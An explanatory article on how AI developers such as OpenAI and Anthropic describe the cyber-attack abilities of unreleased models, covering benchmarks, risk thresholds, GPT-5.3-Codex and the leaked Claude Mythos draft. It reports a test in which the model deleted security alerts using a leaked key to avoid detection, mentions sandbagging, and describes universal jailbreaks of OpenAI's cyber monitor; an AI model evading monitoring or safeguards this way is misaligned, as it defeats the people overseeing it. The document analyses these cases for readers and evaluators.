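# How AI developers disclose and describe the cyber risk of models before release

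## What there is to disclose before a model is released, and to whom

AI developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google test a new model for weeks or months before the general public can use it. Some of the tests measure how well the model can break into computer systems. In late 2025, developers began to publish these findings, or their expectations, before releasing the model. A model counts as unreleased here if it is trained or partly trained but closed to the general public, even if staff or a few chosen customers can use it. Pre-release statements range from a remark to a reporter to a full system card, a long document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers usually publish system cards at release, and some laws now require them in some form.

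Outsiders who read a pre-release statement cannot try the model themselves, so they have to judge the claim from its wording and any evidence the developer attaches. To do that, they need to know roughly what a software attack involves and how to measure a model's ability to carry one out.

### Flaws in software and what people do with them

An online shop might show each customer their order at a web address ending in the order number. If the page checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the order belongs to them, any logged-in visitor who changes the last digit can see a stranger's name, address and purchases. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to make software do what it should not. A short program that counts through the order numbers and saves every page is an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. If the people who maintain the shop's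 software don't know about the problem, it is a zero-day, and no fix exists. If ten thousand shops run the same software, all of them are exposed.

The counting program is also dual-use, or useful for both defending and attacking systems. A security tester hired by the shop would write the same few lines to prove that the flaw is real, and the maintainers would run them again after the repair to check that they no longer work. A model that can read code and run programs can help with every step, from noticing the missing check to proposing the repair. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI ruled out relying on any single remedy, such as restricting what a model knows, because defensive and offensive work often draw on the same knowledge and techniques.

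Most important targets are harder to break into than this shop. Professionals have searched the main web browsers and operating systems for flaws for decades, and careful owners "harden" their systems by installing fixes promptly and turning off whatever they do not need. The most important claims are about hardened targets.

### How developers measure cyber ability

The cheapest test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, which developers borrowed from security competitions. The organiser hides a string of characters, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program, and the player proves the break-in by producing the string. OpenAI reported that its models' score on such challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Its post gives only the percentages, not the number of attempts each model had. A score of 76% is not the chance of breaking into a company,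 because every puzzle has a solution, the player knows that it has one, and no defender is watching. Solutions to old puzzles also circulate online, so a model may have been trained on them, a problem that researchers call contamination. The score can also understate a model's ability once it solves nearly all the puzzles, because the test can't show whether it could solve harder ones.

An exploit benchmark gives the model a real program with a known flaw, often an old version of widely used software, and tests whether the model can produce a working attack. Success might mean that the program runs code supplied by the attacker. This is closer to real work than a puzzle, but the score overstates the model's ability if the testers point to the faulty code or switch off protections that a modern operating system would add. Contamination is again a concern if someone published an exploit for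 the same flaw years ago. A low score can be falsely reassuring, since intruders often get in with stolen passwords, which exploit benchmarks don't test.

In a simulated network, the model starts on one machine and must reach a goal several machines away, such as a database of customer records. This tests whether the model can carry out a long series of steps and recover from its mistakes, which puzzles barely test. The results can overstate the risk, because simulated networks tend to be smaller and tidier than a real company's, and if no defender is on duty, the model doesn't need to avoid detection. They can also understate it, because testers cap each run at a fixed budget, while a real attacker can pay for more attempts or have a person step in when the model gets stuck.

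Testers can also skip staged tests and have the model search for flaws in software that is in current use. Contamination is rarely a problem, because a flaw that nobody knew about cannot have been described in the training data. The number of findings can mislead, however, because a total of several hundred may include duplicates, false alarms and flaws too minor to matter. The total also means little without the number of programs searched and the hours that human experts spent sorting the results. Published evidence may also understate what the model found. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual practice in the field, the finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maintainer and publishes details only after a fix or a deadline, so outsiders may have to wait longest for the most serious discoveries.

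Any of these tests will underestimate a model's abilities if the testers do not try hard enough to draw them out. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developers' policies share an intention to avoid underestimating a model's full capabilities. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers give the model supporting software and extra computing power to approximate the systems that people will probably build with it later. Google acknowledges in the same document that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than a developer puts into assessing them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also addresses the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under test than it would in real conditions. It calls for either a test method that overcomes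 the problem or a cautious upper estimate in place of the measured score.

Even when a test score is sound, developers still have to work out what it means for real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by the leading AI companies, advises them to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the flaw, the technique and the likely damage, and to look for the bottlenecks where AI would help most. A model that finds zero-days could make a great difference to a criminal gang that lacks only a way in, but it changes little for one that already has more stolen passwords than it can use.

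### What the model can do, and what risk remains

To measure the most a model can do, a developer keeps the model's refusals from interfering with the test. The result then describes the model without its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to prevent harmful use of the model or harmful action by it. Google assesses this inherent risk separately from residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The same model can write a working browser exploit in the laboratory and refuse when an ordinary subscriber asks for one.

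In December 2025, OpenAI described its safeguards as layered. It trains models to refuse requests that would enable clear abuse, runs detection systems that may block an answer or pass the request to a less capable model, and hires outside experts to try to get past all of these defenses. It also admitted that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse without severely hampering defensive work. Some risk therefore always remains, and a developer that mentions its safeguards without any measure of how often they fail has omitted the most important information about them.

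Google's list of what may count in a residual risk assessment includes the scale of the release, the record of past misuse and what other companies' public models can already do. Google reasons that its own release adds less risk if a rival has already released a model with the same ability and weaker protections. By that reasoning, a model could go from unacceptable to acceptable without anyone changing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also allows arguments based on comparison, but it commits the company to acknowledging in its risk reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution to the total is small.

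Safeguards also differ with the stage a model has reached. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. Filters on a public product have no effect during the first two stages, or if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can also remove safeguards built into the model.

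### Thresholds, and who has one for cyber

A developer sets a capability threshold by defining a level of ability in advance and saying what stronger safeguards it will apply when a model reaches that level. A reader can then ask whether the evidence meets the definition and whether the developer applied the safeguards. By contrast, the phrase "our most capable model yet" is true of nearly every flagship model and commits the developer to nothing. The three developers' main safety policies compare as follows.

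| Policy | Cyber threshold | What a model must do to reach it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before large-scale internal use |
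| OpenAI, same version | Critical | With tools and no human intervention, find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened real-world critical systems; or, from a broad goal alone, devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
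| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", relative to a world without generative AI | A recommended level of security for the weights; a safety case, meaning a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general external release |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | None | – | – |

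OpenAI's definitions describe things a model does, so an outsider with access could in principle check them, but terms such as "reasonably hardened" and "many" systems leave plenty of room for interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high, and warns that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. It still rates cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that users reach only through the developer's servers, because small misuse would probably come to light first and the developer could then withdraw the model. That reassurance looks weaker for zero-days than for most kinds of misuse, because an attacker who has used a model to collect unknown flaws still has them after the developer cuts off access.

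OpenAI has also described High in more than one way. Its December 2025 post describes models that can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites. The framework's conditions, which stress automation, are slightly different. A model that makes a skilled intruder much faster but leaves the intruder in charge fits the post's description but arguably not the framework's. A model that automates attacks through known but unrepaired flaws fits the framework's but arguably not the post's. To interpret "High" in a headline, a reader needs to know which wording the developer meant.

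OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) placed earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol among them, at High; Astra became the first at Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The definitions may not last much longer. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. (Hugging Face is a company whose systems an unreleased OpenAI model had breached.)

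Google's threshold is harder to test from outside because it rests on expected harm. Applying it requires estimating how many additional serious attacks would happen and how bad they would be, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version of the framework an improvement, but found that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

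Anthropic's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyber risk. The changelog records no cyber threshold being added or removed between the February 2026 rewrite and July, so the versions in force when Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos that spring almost certainly had none either. Anthropic therefore could not report Mythos as crossing a cyber threshold in this policy, and readers had to judge its claims by other means. The company may still address cyber risk elsewhere, because its policy leaves duties under laws such as California's SB 53 to separate documents. OpenAI similarly keeps a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a broader category of "cyber offense".

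### Who reads a warning

OpenAI said it issued its August 2026 warning to be transparent with the public and with the safety and security communities. These audiences want different things, and the warning also has other readers.

Defenders have the most to gain from advance warning. A hospital's IT staff, for example, can install fixes faster, disconnect forgotten machines from the internet, and apply to a trusted access programme, which gives vetted security professionals cyber abilities that ordinary users do not get. But a warning without a date or any hint of what kind of software is at risk gives them little to plan around beyond doing overdue work sooner. The maintainers of a particular program need a private report of the specific flaw far more than a press statement.

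Customers want to know when the model will be available and whether it will do their work. The safeguards matter to them too, because a software firm that tests its own product for flaws may trigger the same filters as a criminal.

Governments can ask to test the model themselves, pass warnings to the operators of power grids, and receive details that would be unsafe to publish. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, often tests models before release. Google says it aims to share information with the appropriate authorities, possibly including test results and plans for safeguards, if a model reaches a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This commitment does not apply if Google concludes that its own safeguards have dealt with the risk.

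Investors may take the same warning as good news, since a model that alarms its developer is presumably more capable than rival models. This gives developers some reason to overstate the risk. Most members of the public can do little beyond installing updates and putting pressure on politicians.

Attackers who read even a bare announcement learn that a method works and is worth copying. Those who already know of flaws that defenders don't may hurry to use them before a defender's model finds them. Details would help attackers more. A working exploit for a named product is about the best proof a developer could offer a sceptical defender, but it would help an attacker just as much until the fix is out. A developer that makes an announcement before then therefore has to ask defenders for some trust.

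### An earlier case: GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had faced a similar choice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote text. It held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive writing in bulk. It published a version with 124 million parameters instead, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

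Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, defended the staged release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) as a way to gain time to study risks and benefits between releases. During that time, partner researchers at Cornell University surveyed readers, who rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next-largest model. OpenAI monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse.

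We cannot tell from that record whether the delay prevented harm or the danger was slight to begin with. Two Brown University graduates had already published their own replica of the full model in August. OpenAI also could not reverse the last stage of the release, because anyone could download GPT-2 and keep it. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access, which they can later widen or narrow for particular users.

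### Six questions for reading a pre-release statement

1. What does the developer claim? Finding a flaw is a lesser feat than writing a working exploit for it, and a forecast about future models is not a finding about an existing one.
2. Compared with what? The yardstick may be the developer's previous model, a rival's, a human expert or a threshold set beforehand.
3. On what evidence? It matters which kind of test produced the result, how many attempts the model had, and whether the developer shows all the results or a selection.
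4. Who checked it? An outside body that ran the model itself offers more than one that read the developer's summary.
5. How certain is the developer? "Has reached" is a finding, while "cannot rule out" may mean only that the tests ran out of room.
6. Under what access and safeguards? A result from an unfiltered model in a laboratory is a poor guide to what a subscriber can do with the product, and a much better one to what a thief could do with the weights.

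## OpenAI's warning about future models, December 2025, and the release of GPT-5.3-Codex

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI said it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High, its second-highest cyber threshold. It did not name a model or give a date. Because this was a planning assumption rather than a prediction, nobody could have proved it wrong.

OpenAI had made a bolder forecast three weeks before the warning. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which covers a model from its Codex line for programmers, placed that model below High but said OpenAI expected others to cross the threshold "in the near future". The day after the warning, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that, in final tests, GPT-5.2 had no "plausible chance" of reaching High in cyber. OpenAI presumably had most of those results when it wrote the warning, so it can't have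 meant "each new model" literally. GPT-5.2-Codex followed a week later. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) placed this model below High too and repeated the forecast for the near future.

### What the rise from 27% to 76% shows

The only measurements in the warning were capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to OpenAI's November system card, the puzzles were public, of professional difficulty, and required at least two linked steps each. The model worked on a Linux machine with common hacking tools installed. OpenAI gave it 16 attempts at each puzzle and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

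Allowing twelve attempts at each puzzle raises the score considerably. If every puzzle were equally hard and a single attempt succeeded with probability p, the score would be 1 − (1 − p)^12. A model would then need to succeed in only about 11% of single attempts to score 76%. For a score of 27% it would need less than 3%, assuming that OpenAI scored GPT-5 in the same way. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrations. The score is a poor guide to attacks on defended networks partly because a model can fail a puzzle eleven times without penalty, whereas any failed attempt on a monitored network might set off an alarm.

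OpenAI named GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's ability to keep working for long periods as one of the main causes of its higher scores. When the model fills its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once, it condenses its work so far and carries on, a process OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows in the tests. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, Fouad Matin of OpenAI called the ability to work for long periods "the forcing function" behind the warning because it makes brute-force attacks possible, but he added that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily." The warning had described High in terms of well-defended systems and stealthy intrusions, but OpenAI's published evidence was mostly about a style of attack that Matin expected defenders to catch.

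Irregular, an outside security firm, did not find the same jump when it ran its own challenges on both models. OpenAI included the results in the November card. GPT-5 solved 11 of 17 medium challenges and one of six hard ones, while the newer model solved nine of the medium challenges and none of the hard ones. Irregular had too little time to make full use of compaction, so it may well have underestimated the newer model. Its results also suggest that the newer model improved little apart from compaction.

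The 27% may be too low a starting point as well. For *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in live competitions with newly written puzzles, which rules out contamination. It finished 25th of 368 active teams in one of the year's hardest events, although people pasted in the puzzles and sometimes had to give it an error message. In August, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that their company's automated testing system broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time once it ran on GPT-5. XBOW sells that system, so it has an interest in the result, but OpenAI also said that the GPT-5 scores were likely "lower bounds".

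OpenAI's warning left out better evidence that abilities were rising. In August, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 could not complete any of its simulated networks unaided. By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had completed all four of the networks used to compare the two models. These networks had no active defenders either, but completing one requires a chain of attacks from machine to machine, which is much closer to OpenAI's description of High capability than solving a puzzle is.

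### Altman's post and the February release

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the warning more definite on 23 January 2026. He wrote on X that the company was "going to reach the Cybersecurity High level" soon, according to VOI's *OpenAI Prepares a Series of Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement*. In the same post, he promised a month of Codex launches. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, OpenAI would begin by restricting its products to keep people from using them for cybercrime, and would later put more effort into helping people fix flaws. Altman also argued for releasing current models quickly, so that people could use them to secure software before stronger models arrived.

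OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to paying ChatGPT users on 5 February, eight weeks after the December warning. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls this the first launch that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that threshold but could not rule it out.

To reach that decision, OpenAI first studied past attacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It chose one test for each skill and set a pass mark, which it calls a canary threshold. OpenAI calls passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

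| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Limits that OpenAI acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Solve hacking puzzles | – | About the same as GPT-5.2-Codex | Isolated skills and scripted attack paths |
| CVE-Bench | Break into web applications with real flaws, from outside and without seeing their code | 87% | 90% | Web applications only |
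| Cyber Range | Carry out a whole attack on a simulated network | 53% | 80% | No hardened targets; tidier than a real network |

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High in December because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is the test of consistency. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex differ by only three percentage points on that test, or about three runs out of 102, since OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times. OpenAI did not give the pass mark in the card's text, so readers cannot tell how narrowly GPT-5.2-Codex missed it or GPT-5.3-Codex cleared it.

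The two models differed more on the simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15, up from eight, although OpenAI counted a network as completed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. On one network, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program elsewhere on the network, work out its flaw and use it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

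One of the model's three failures was on the network that tested whether it could avoid detection. In its early attempts, the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log, used it to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed this gap, the model kept trying similar tricks and failed. The episode is not reassuring, because real networks contain similar mistakes, but Matin's December statement about defended environments still roughly held.

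Results from outside testing were mixed again. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 86% of attempts at Irregular's network challenges, against 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It did no better at finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%) and about the same at evading defenses (53% against 52%). GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had judged to have no plausible chance of reaching High, matched or beat the new model in all three categories, although the comparison is not quite fair because Irregular ran it with different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks under realistic constraints.

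The strongest evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex might have reached High came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models. Its specialists used the model to find previously unknown bugs in open- and closed-source software, and it was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. That comes close to the second part of the definition of High, which concerns automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. But OpenAI did not report how many bugs the specialists found, how serious they were or whether the model could exploit them. Nobody had shown whether GPT-5.3-Codex could automate an attack on a hardened target. The evidence was enough to justify treating the model as High, but not to claim that it had reached that level.

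### The safeguards that followed

Because OpenAI treated the model as High, it trained it to refuse clearly harmful requests and added a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity and a slower model judges whether it is dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for users, the company sends high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that outside developers had to wait for full access through the API, which lets them build the model into their own software and run it at scale. Ordinary users who logged in got the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, but those who used them often had to verify their identity through a trusted access programme.

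OpenAI also published measurements of how often these defenses fail. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second stage of the monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts and 88.8% of dangerous answers. Only about a quarter of the answers it flagged were actually dangerous, so human reviewers must sort through many false alarms. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the monitor on many different requests, and found six complete ones. UK AISI developed its own in about ten hours, and it succeeded on roughly 78% of a set of forbidden requests with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, mainly because such jailbreaks are hard to find and the company could still detect and ban the people who used them. That argument is more convincing for long campaigns than for a single use of the model to obtain a previously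 unknown vulnerability.

OpenAI did not apply everything the framework appears to require at High. The framework calls for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before large-scale internal use. OpenAI said in the card that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant this requirement to apply only to models that can also work independently for long periods. The launch later drew a complaint that OpenAI had broken California law.

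### How "could reach" became "has crossed"

If a developer announces that a model has reached a threshold, it claims that its evidence meets the definition. If it treats the model as High, it applies the safeguards that High requires but leaves open whether the model meets the definition. If it writes that a future model could reach High, it has not measured anything yet. A security manager who reads that a model has reached a threshold should assume that attackers with access to it have the ability the threshold describes. The other two statements call for some caution but don't justify that assumption.

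OpenAI itself blurred the distinction. On the day it published the system card, Altman described GPT-5.3-Codex on X as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Goldman quoted both his post and the caveat about definitive evidence, and attributed the restrictions to OpenAI's view that the model "has crossed a new cybersecurity risk threshold". This was a fair reading of Altman's post but did not accurately describe the card. SecurityBrief Asia came closer to the card's wording by writing that OpenAI "classifies" the model as High, and it also included the caveat.

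Some press coverage had already made OpenAI's December warning sound more certain than it was. Axios quoted OpenAI's sentence accurately, but its headline called high risk "likely". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that upcoming systems "may reach" High. A few lines later, however, the chief executive of a security company refers to OpenAI's warning "that new models pose 'high' cybersecurity risks", which presents a planning assumption as a fact about existing products. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a short item for Bloomberg, stayed closest to the original, with "Planning as Though" in the headline.

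The press also reported High capability as high risk, although risk depends on safeguards as well. Reporters are not solely to blame, since OpenAI's own system cards describe models as "High risk" in biology.

### The biology warning of June 2025

OpenAI had given a similar warning about biology six months earlier. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected that upcoming models "will reach" the High level, meaning that they could give meaningful help to novices trying to create biological or chemical threats. Unlike the December warning, this was a prediction. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, narrowed it to some successors of o3, a model then in use, in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). The word "imminent" was Axios' own, and Heidecke gave no date. Nolan's *OpenAI warns its future models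 will have a higher risk of aiding* (2025) kept OpenAI's "will" in its headline but again replaced capability with risk.

Unlike in December, OpenAI published no test scores with the June warning. It did announce a summit the following month for government researchers and nonprofit groups, and it had already put early versions of its biology safeguards on o3, which was still below the threshold. In July it released ChatGPT Agent with the High label and safeguards as a precaution. Axios wrote in December that the prediction had come true and that ChatGPT Agent "did indeed rate" high. But in the GPT-5.2 card, published the day after that article and about five months after ChatGPT Agent's release, OpenAI still reported no definitive evidence that its latest models could give novices such help, and described them as "on the cusp".

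### Whether early warnings are worth giving

Cyber safeguards take time to build, so a developer has reason to start before it has proof that a model is High. OpenAI described its safeguards as the result of months of work, and it modelled the two-stage monitor on the one it had built for biology. If it had waited for proof, it would have had to delay the release or go ahead without the safeguards. But the need to prepare early doesn't by itself justify a public warning, because a company can prepare without telling anyone. The warning has to be useful to people outside the company.

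In its December warning, OpenAI told maintainers of non-commercial open-source software that it planned to offer some projects free checks with Aardvark, its tool for finding and fixing flaws. It also told security teams that a trusted access programme was coming. The warning was of little use to others because OpenAI gave no date and did not say which systems were most exposed. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine advised companies to get "the fundamentals" right, but that advice already applied before the warning.

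A warning about models that do not exist yet should also be less suspect than one made at a launch, when the company has a product to sell. This applies only partly to the December warning, because the post promoted Aardvark, then in private testing, and eight days later OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2-Codex as having "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities". Still, a company that only wanted to advertise would probably not have published, the day after the warning, a system card that put its newest model well short of the threshold.

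The more serious problem is that the warnings were repeated. Between 18 November and 23 January, OpenAI or Altman announced four times that High was near or possible, but all three models with new system cards in that period fell short of it. A reader who had begun to ignore these announcements by late January would have missed the one that soon mattered. The label also became less informative once OpenAI started treating models as High. In March, OpenAI applied the same cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). When OpenAI wrote in August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, it reused wording from its introduction of GPT-5.3-Codex, which anyone with a paid ChatGPT account could use on the day it was announced.

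## The leaked Claude Mythos draft and the "step change" statement, March 2026

Outsiders found Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos before the company had finished it, so Anthropic, unlike OpenAI with its warnings, could not choose when to publish. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune on the evening of Thursday 26 March 2026, reported that a draft blog post about the model had been open to anyone who searched for it, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files.

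The leak occurred because Anthropic's blog ran on an off-the-shelf content management system that gives each uploaded file a public web address by default, and apparently nobody had changed the setting. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge found the files. Many were leftover banners and logos, though the title of one referred to an employee's parental leave. After Fortune told Anthropic about the problem that Thursday, the company removed public access to the files, blamed "human error" and called the material "early drafts of content considered for publication".

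The draft post already had headings and a publication date, so Anthropic was probably close to a launch. It used two names, Mythos and Capybara, apparently for the same model, which it placed in a new tier above Opus, until then Anthropic's largest and most expensive line. OpenAI's December warning was about future models, whereas Anthropic had finished training this one and was testing it with a few customers.

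### Two descriptions of the same model

A spokesperson answered Fortune's questions with a short statement that confirmed the model but repeated none of the draft's warnings.

| | Leaked draft | Spokesperson's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability | "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" | "a step change and the most capable we've built to date" |
| Cyber ability | "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" | "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" |
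| Danger | Coming models will exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders" | None mentioned |
| Evidence | "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6, without figures | None |

Nolan quotes no scores or test names from the draft. Without them, "dramatically higher" could describe almost any result. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, had improved sharply on simulated networks but barely at breaking into web applications. A writer could have called the first result dramatic and left out the second.

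In the draft's most alarming sentence, Anthropic wrote that Mythos "presages an upcoming wave of models" that would outpace defenders. This forecast is a weaker claim than saying that Mythos itself would outpace them. In private, the company seems to have been blunter about Mythos. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Unreleased Claude Mythos Might Be The Most Advanced AI Model Yet*, Axios reported on 29 March that Anthropic had been warning senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely in 2026. Some details are fit only for officials, but if the Axios report was right, Anthropic was warning them about attacks that year while its public statement mentioned no danger.

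### What "step change" asserts

The spokesperson applied the phrase "step change", which means a jump rather than gradual progress, to the model as a whole. For cybersecurity, they claimed only "meaningful advances" and did not say whether the model had become better at finding flaws, writing exploits or carrying an attack through a network. The spokesperson compared the model only with Anthropic's earlier ones and cited no tests or outside checks. Paz and Pauwels had examined the files, not the model. The words "We consider" fairly marked the claim as the company's opinion, but readers could not tell whether it was based on a measurement or an impression. Readers also could not tell whether the advances appeared in a laboratory version without safeguards or in the version that customers were using.

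To test the phrase, a reader would need a named benchmark, the previous model's score on it and the score that the trend predicted. The size of the step is then the new score minus the predicted one, where

predicted score = previous score + (usual gain per month × months since the previous model).

Suppose three flagship models, released six months apart, scored 40%, 50% and 60%. On that trend, a fourth model released six months later would score 70%. If it scores 72%, it is the developer's most capable model to date and a meaningful advance, but not a step change. If it scores 90%, it is 20 points above the trend, but the reader also needs to know how far earlier models strayed from it. A 20-point gap is a clear break if they were usually within two points of the trend, and much less impressive if they often missed it by fifteen.

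The choice of trend would matter a great deal for Mythos. Opus 4.6 was only about seven weeks old, so a trend over time would predict very little improvement, and even a moderate gain would look like a jump. But Mythos was also larger and more expensive to run, and the same gain might be in line with a trend based on size or cost.

Anthropic had a baseline for comparison. Techzine noted in its account of the leak that Opus 4.6 had recently taken first place on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with 65.4%. That left nearly 35 points of room for improvement. A new score would have given readers something to check, though it would have supported the general claim more than the cyber one, because Terminal-Bench is not a hacking test.

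Anthropic's statement gave no figure for the size of the improvement, so it was compatible with different readings. According to the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, the bank Berenberg expected incremental advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity, the three fields in which Anthropic had claimed "meaningful" advances. Financial Express' *What is Anthropic Claude Mythos?* suggested that the model could make the cybersecurity sector "extinct" if it lived up to its promise. Tangermann, in *Anthropic Just Leaked Upcoming Model With "Unprecedented Cybersecurity Risks"*, called such claims "pretty standard fare" and recalled that GPT-5 had fallen short of OpenAI's promises. Anthropic published test results twelve days later, and outsiders disagreed about whether they showed a break from the trend.

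### What other outlets added

The most widely repeated phrase from the leak may not have been Anthropic's. Nolan wrote, in her own words, that the company believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg story, and Tangermann both quoted "poses unprecedented cybersecurity risks" as the draft's wording. The sentences Nolan quotes from the draft do not contain the word "unprecedented"; in them, Anthropic said it wanted to act with "extra caution" and to understand the model's near-term cyber risks.

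Some outlets credited Mythos with additional abilities. The longer PYMNTS article stated, without giving a source, that earlier models respond one step at a time while Mythos moves across systems and completes operations without waiting for a person. Nothing that Nolan quotes supports this contrast, and the same article undermines it a few paragraphs later by reporting that an earlier Claude model carried out 80–90% of a hacking campaign on its own.

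Other outlets got the origin of the claims wrong. Financial Express attributed "step-change" to the leaked documents, although the phrase came from the spokesperson. RTTNews' *Cybersecurity Stocks Fall After Anthropic AI Security Report* (2026) called the leak a "recent report from Anthropic", which made an abandoned or unfinished draft sound like an official publication. *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026), by the broker XTB, explained the leak by describing Claude Code Security, a tool Anthropic had launched publicly in February. Berenberg wrongly told clients that Anthropic had confirmed nothing.

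Anthropic was in the best position to correct these errors because it had the draft and the test results. PYMNTS asked the company for comment and got no immediate reply.

### The fall in cybersecurity shares

On Friday 27 March, the first day of trading after Fortune's article, shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable fell by between 5% and 11%, according to a later article, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026). Financial Express put the combined loss of CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Tenable at about $14.5 billion.

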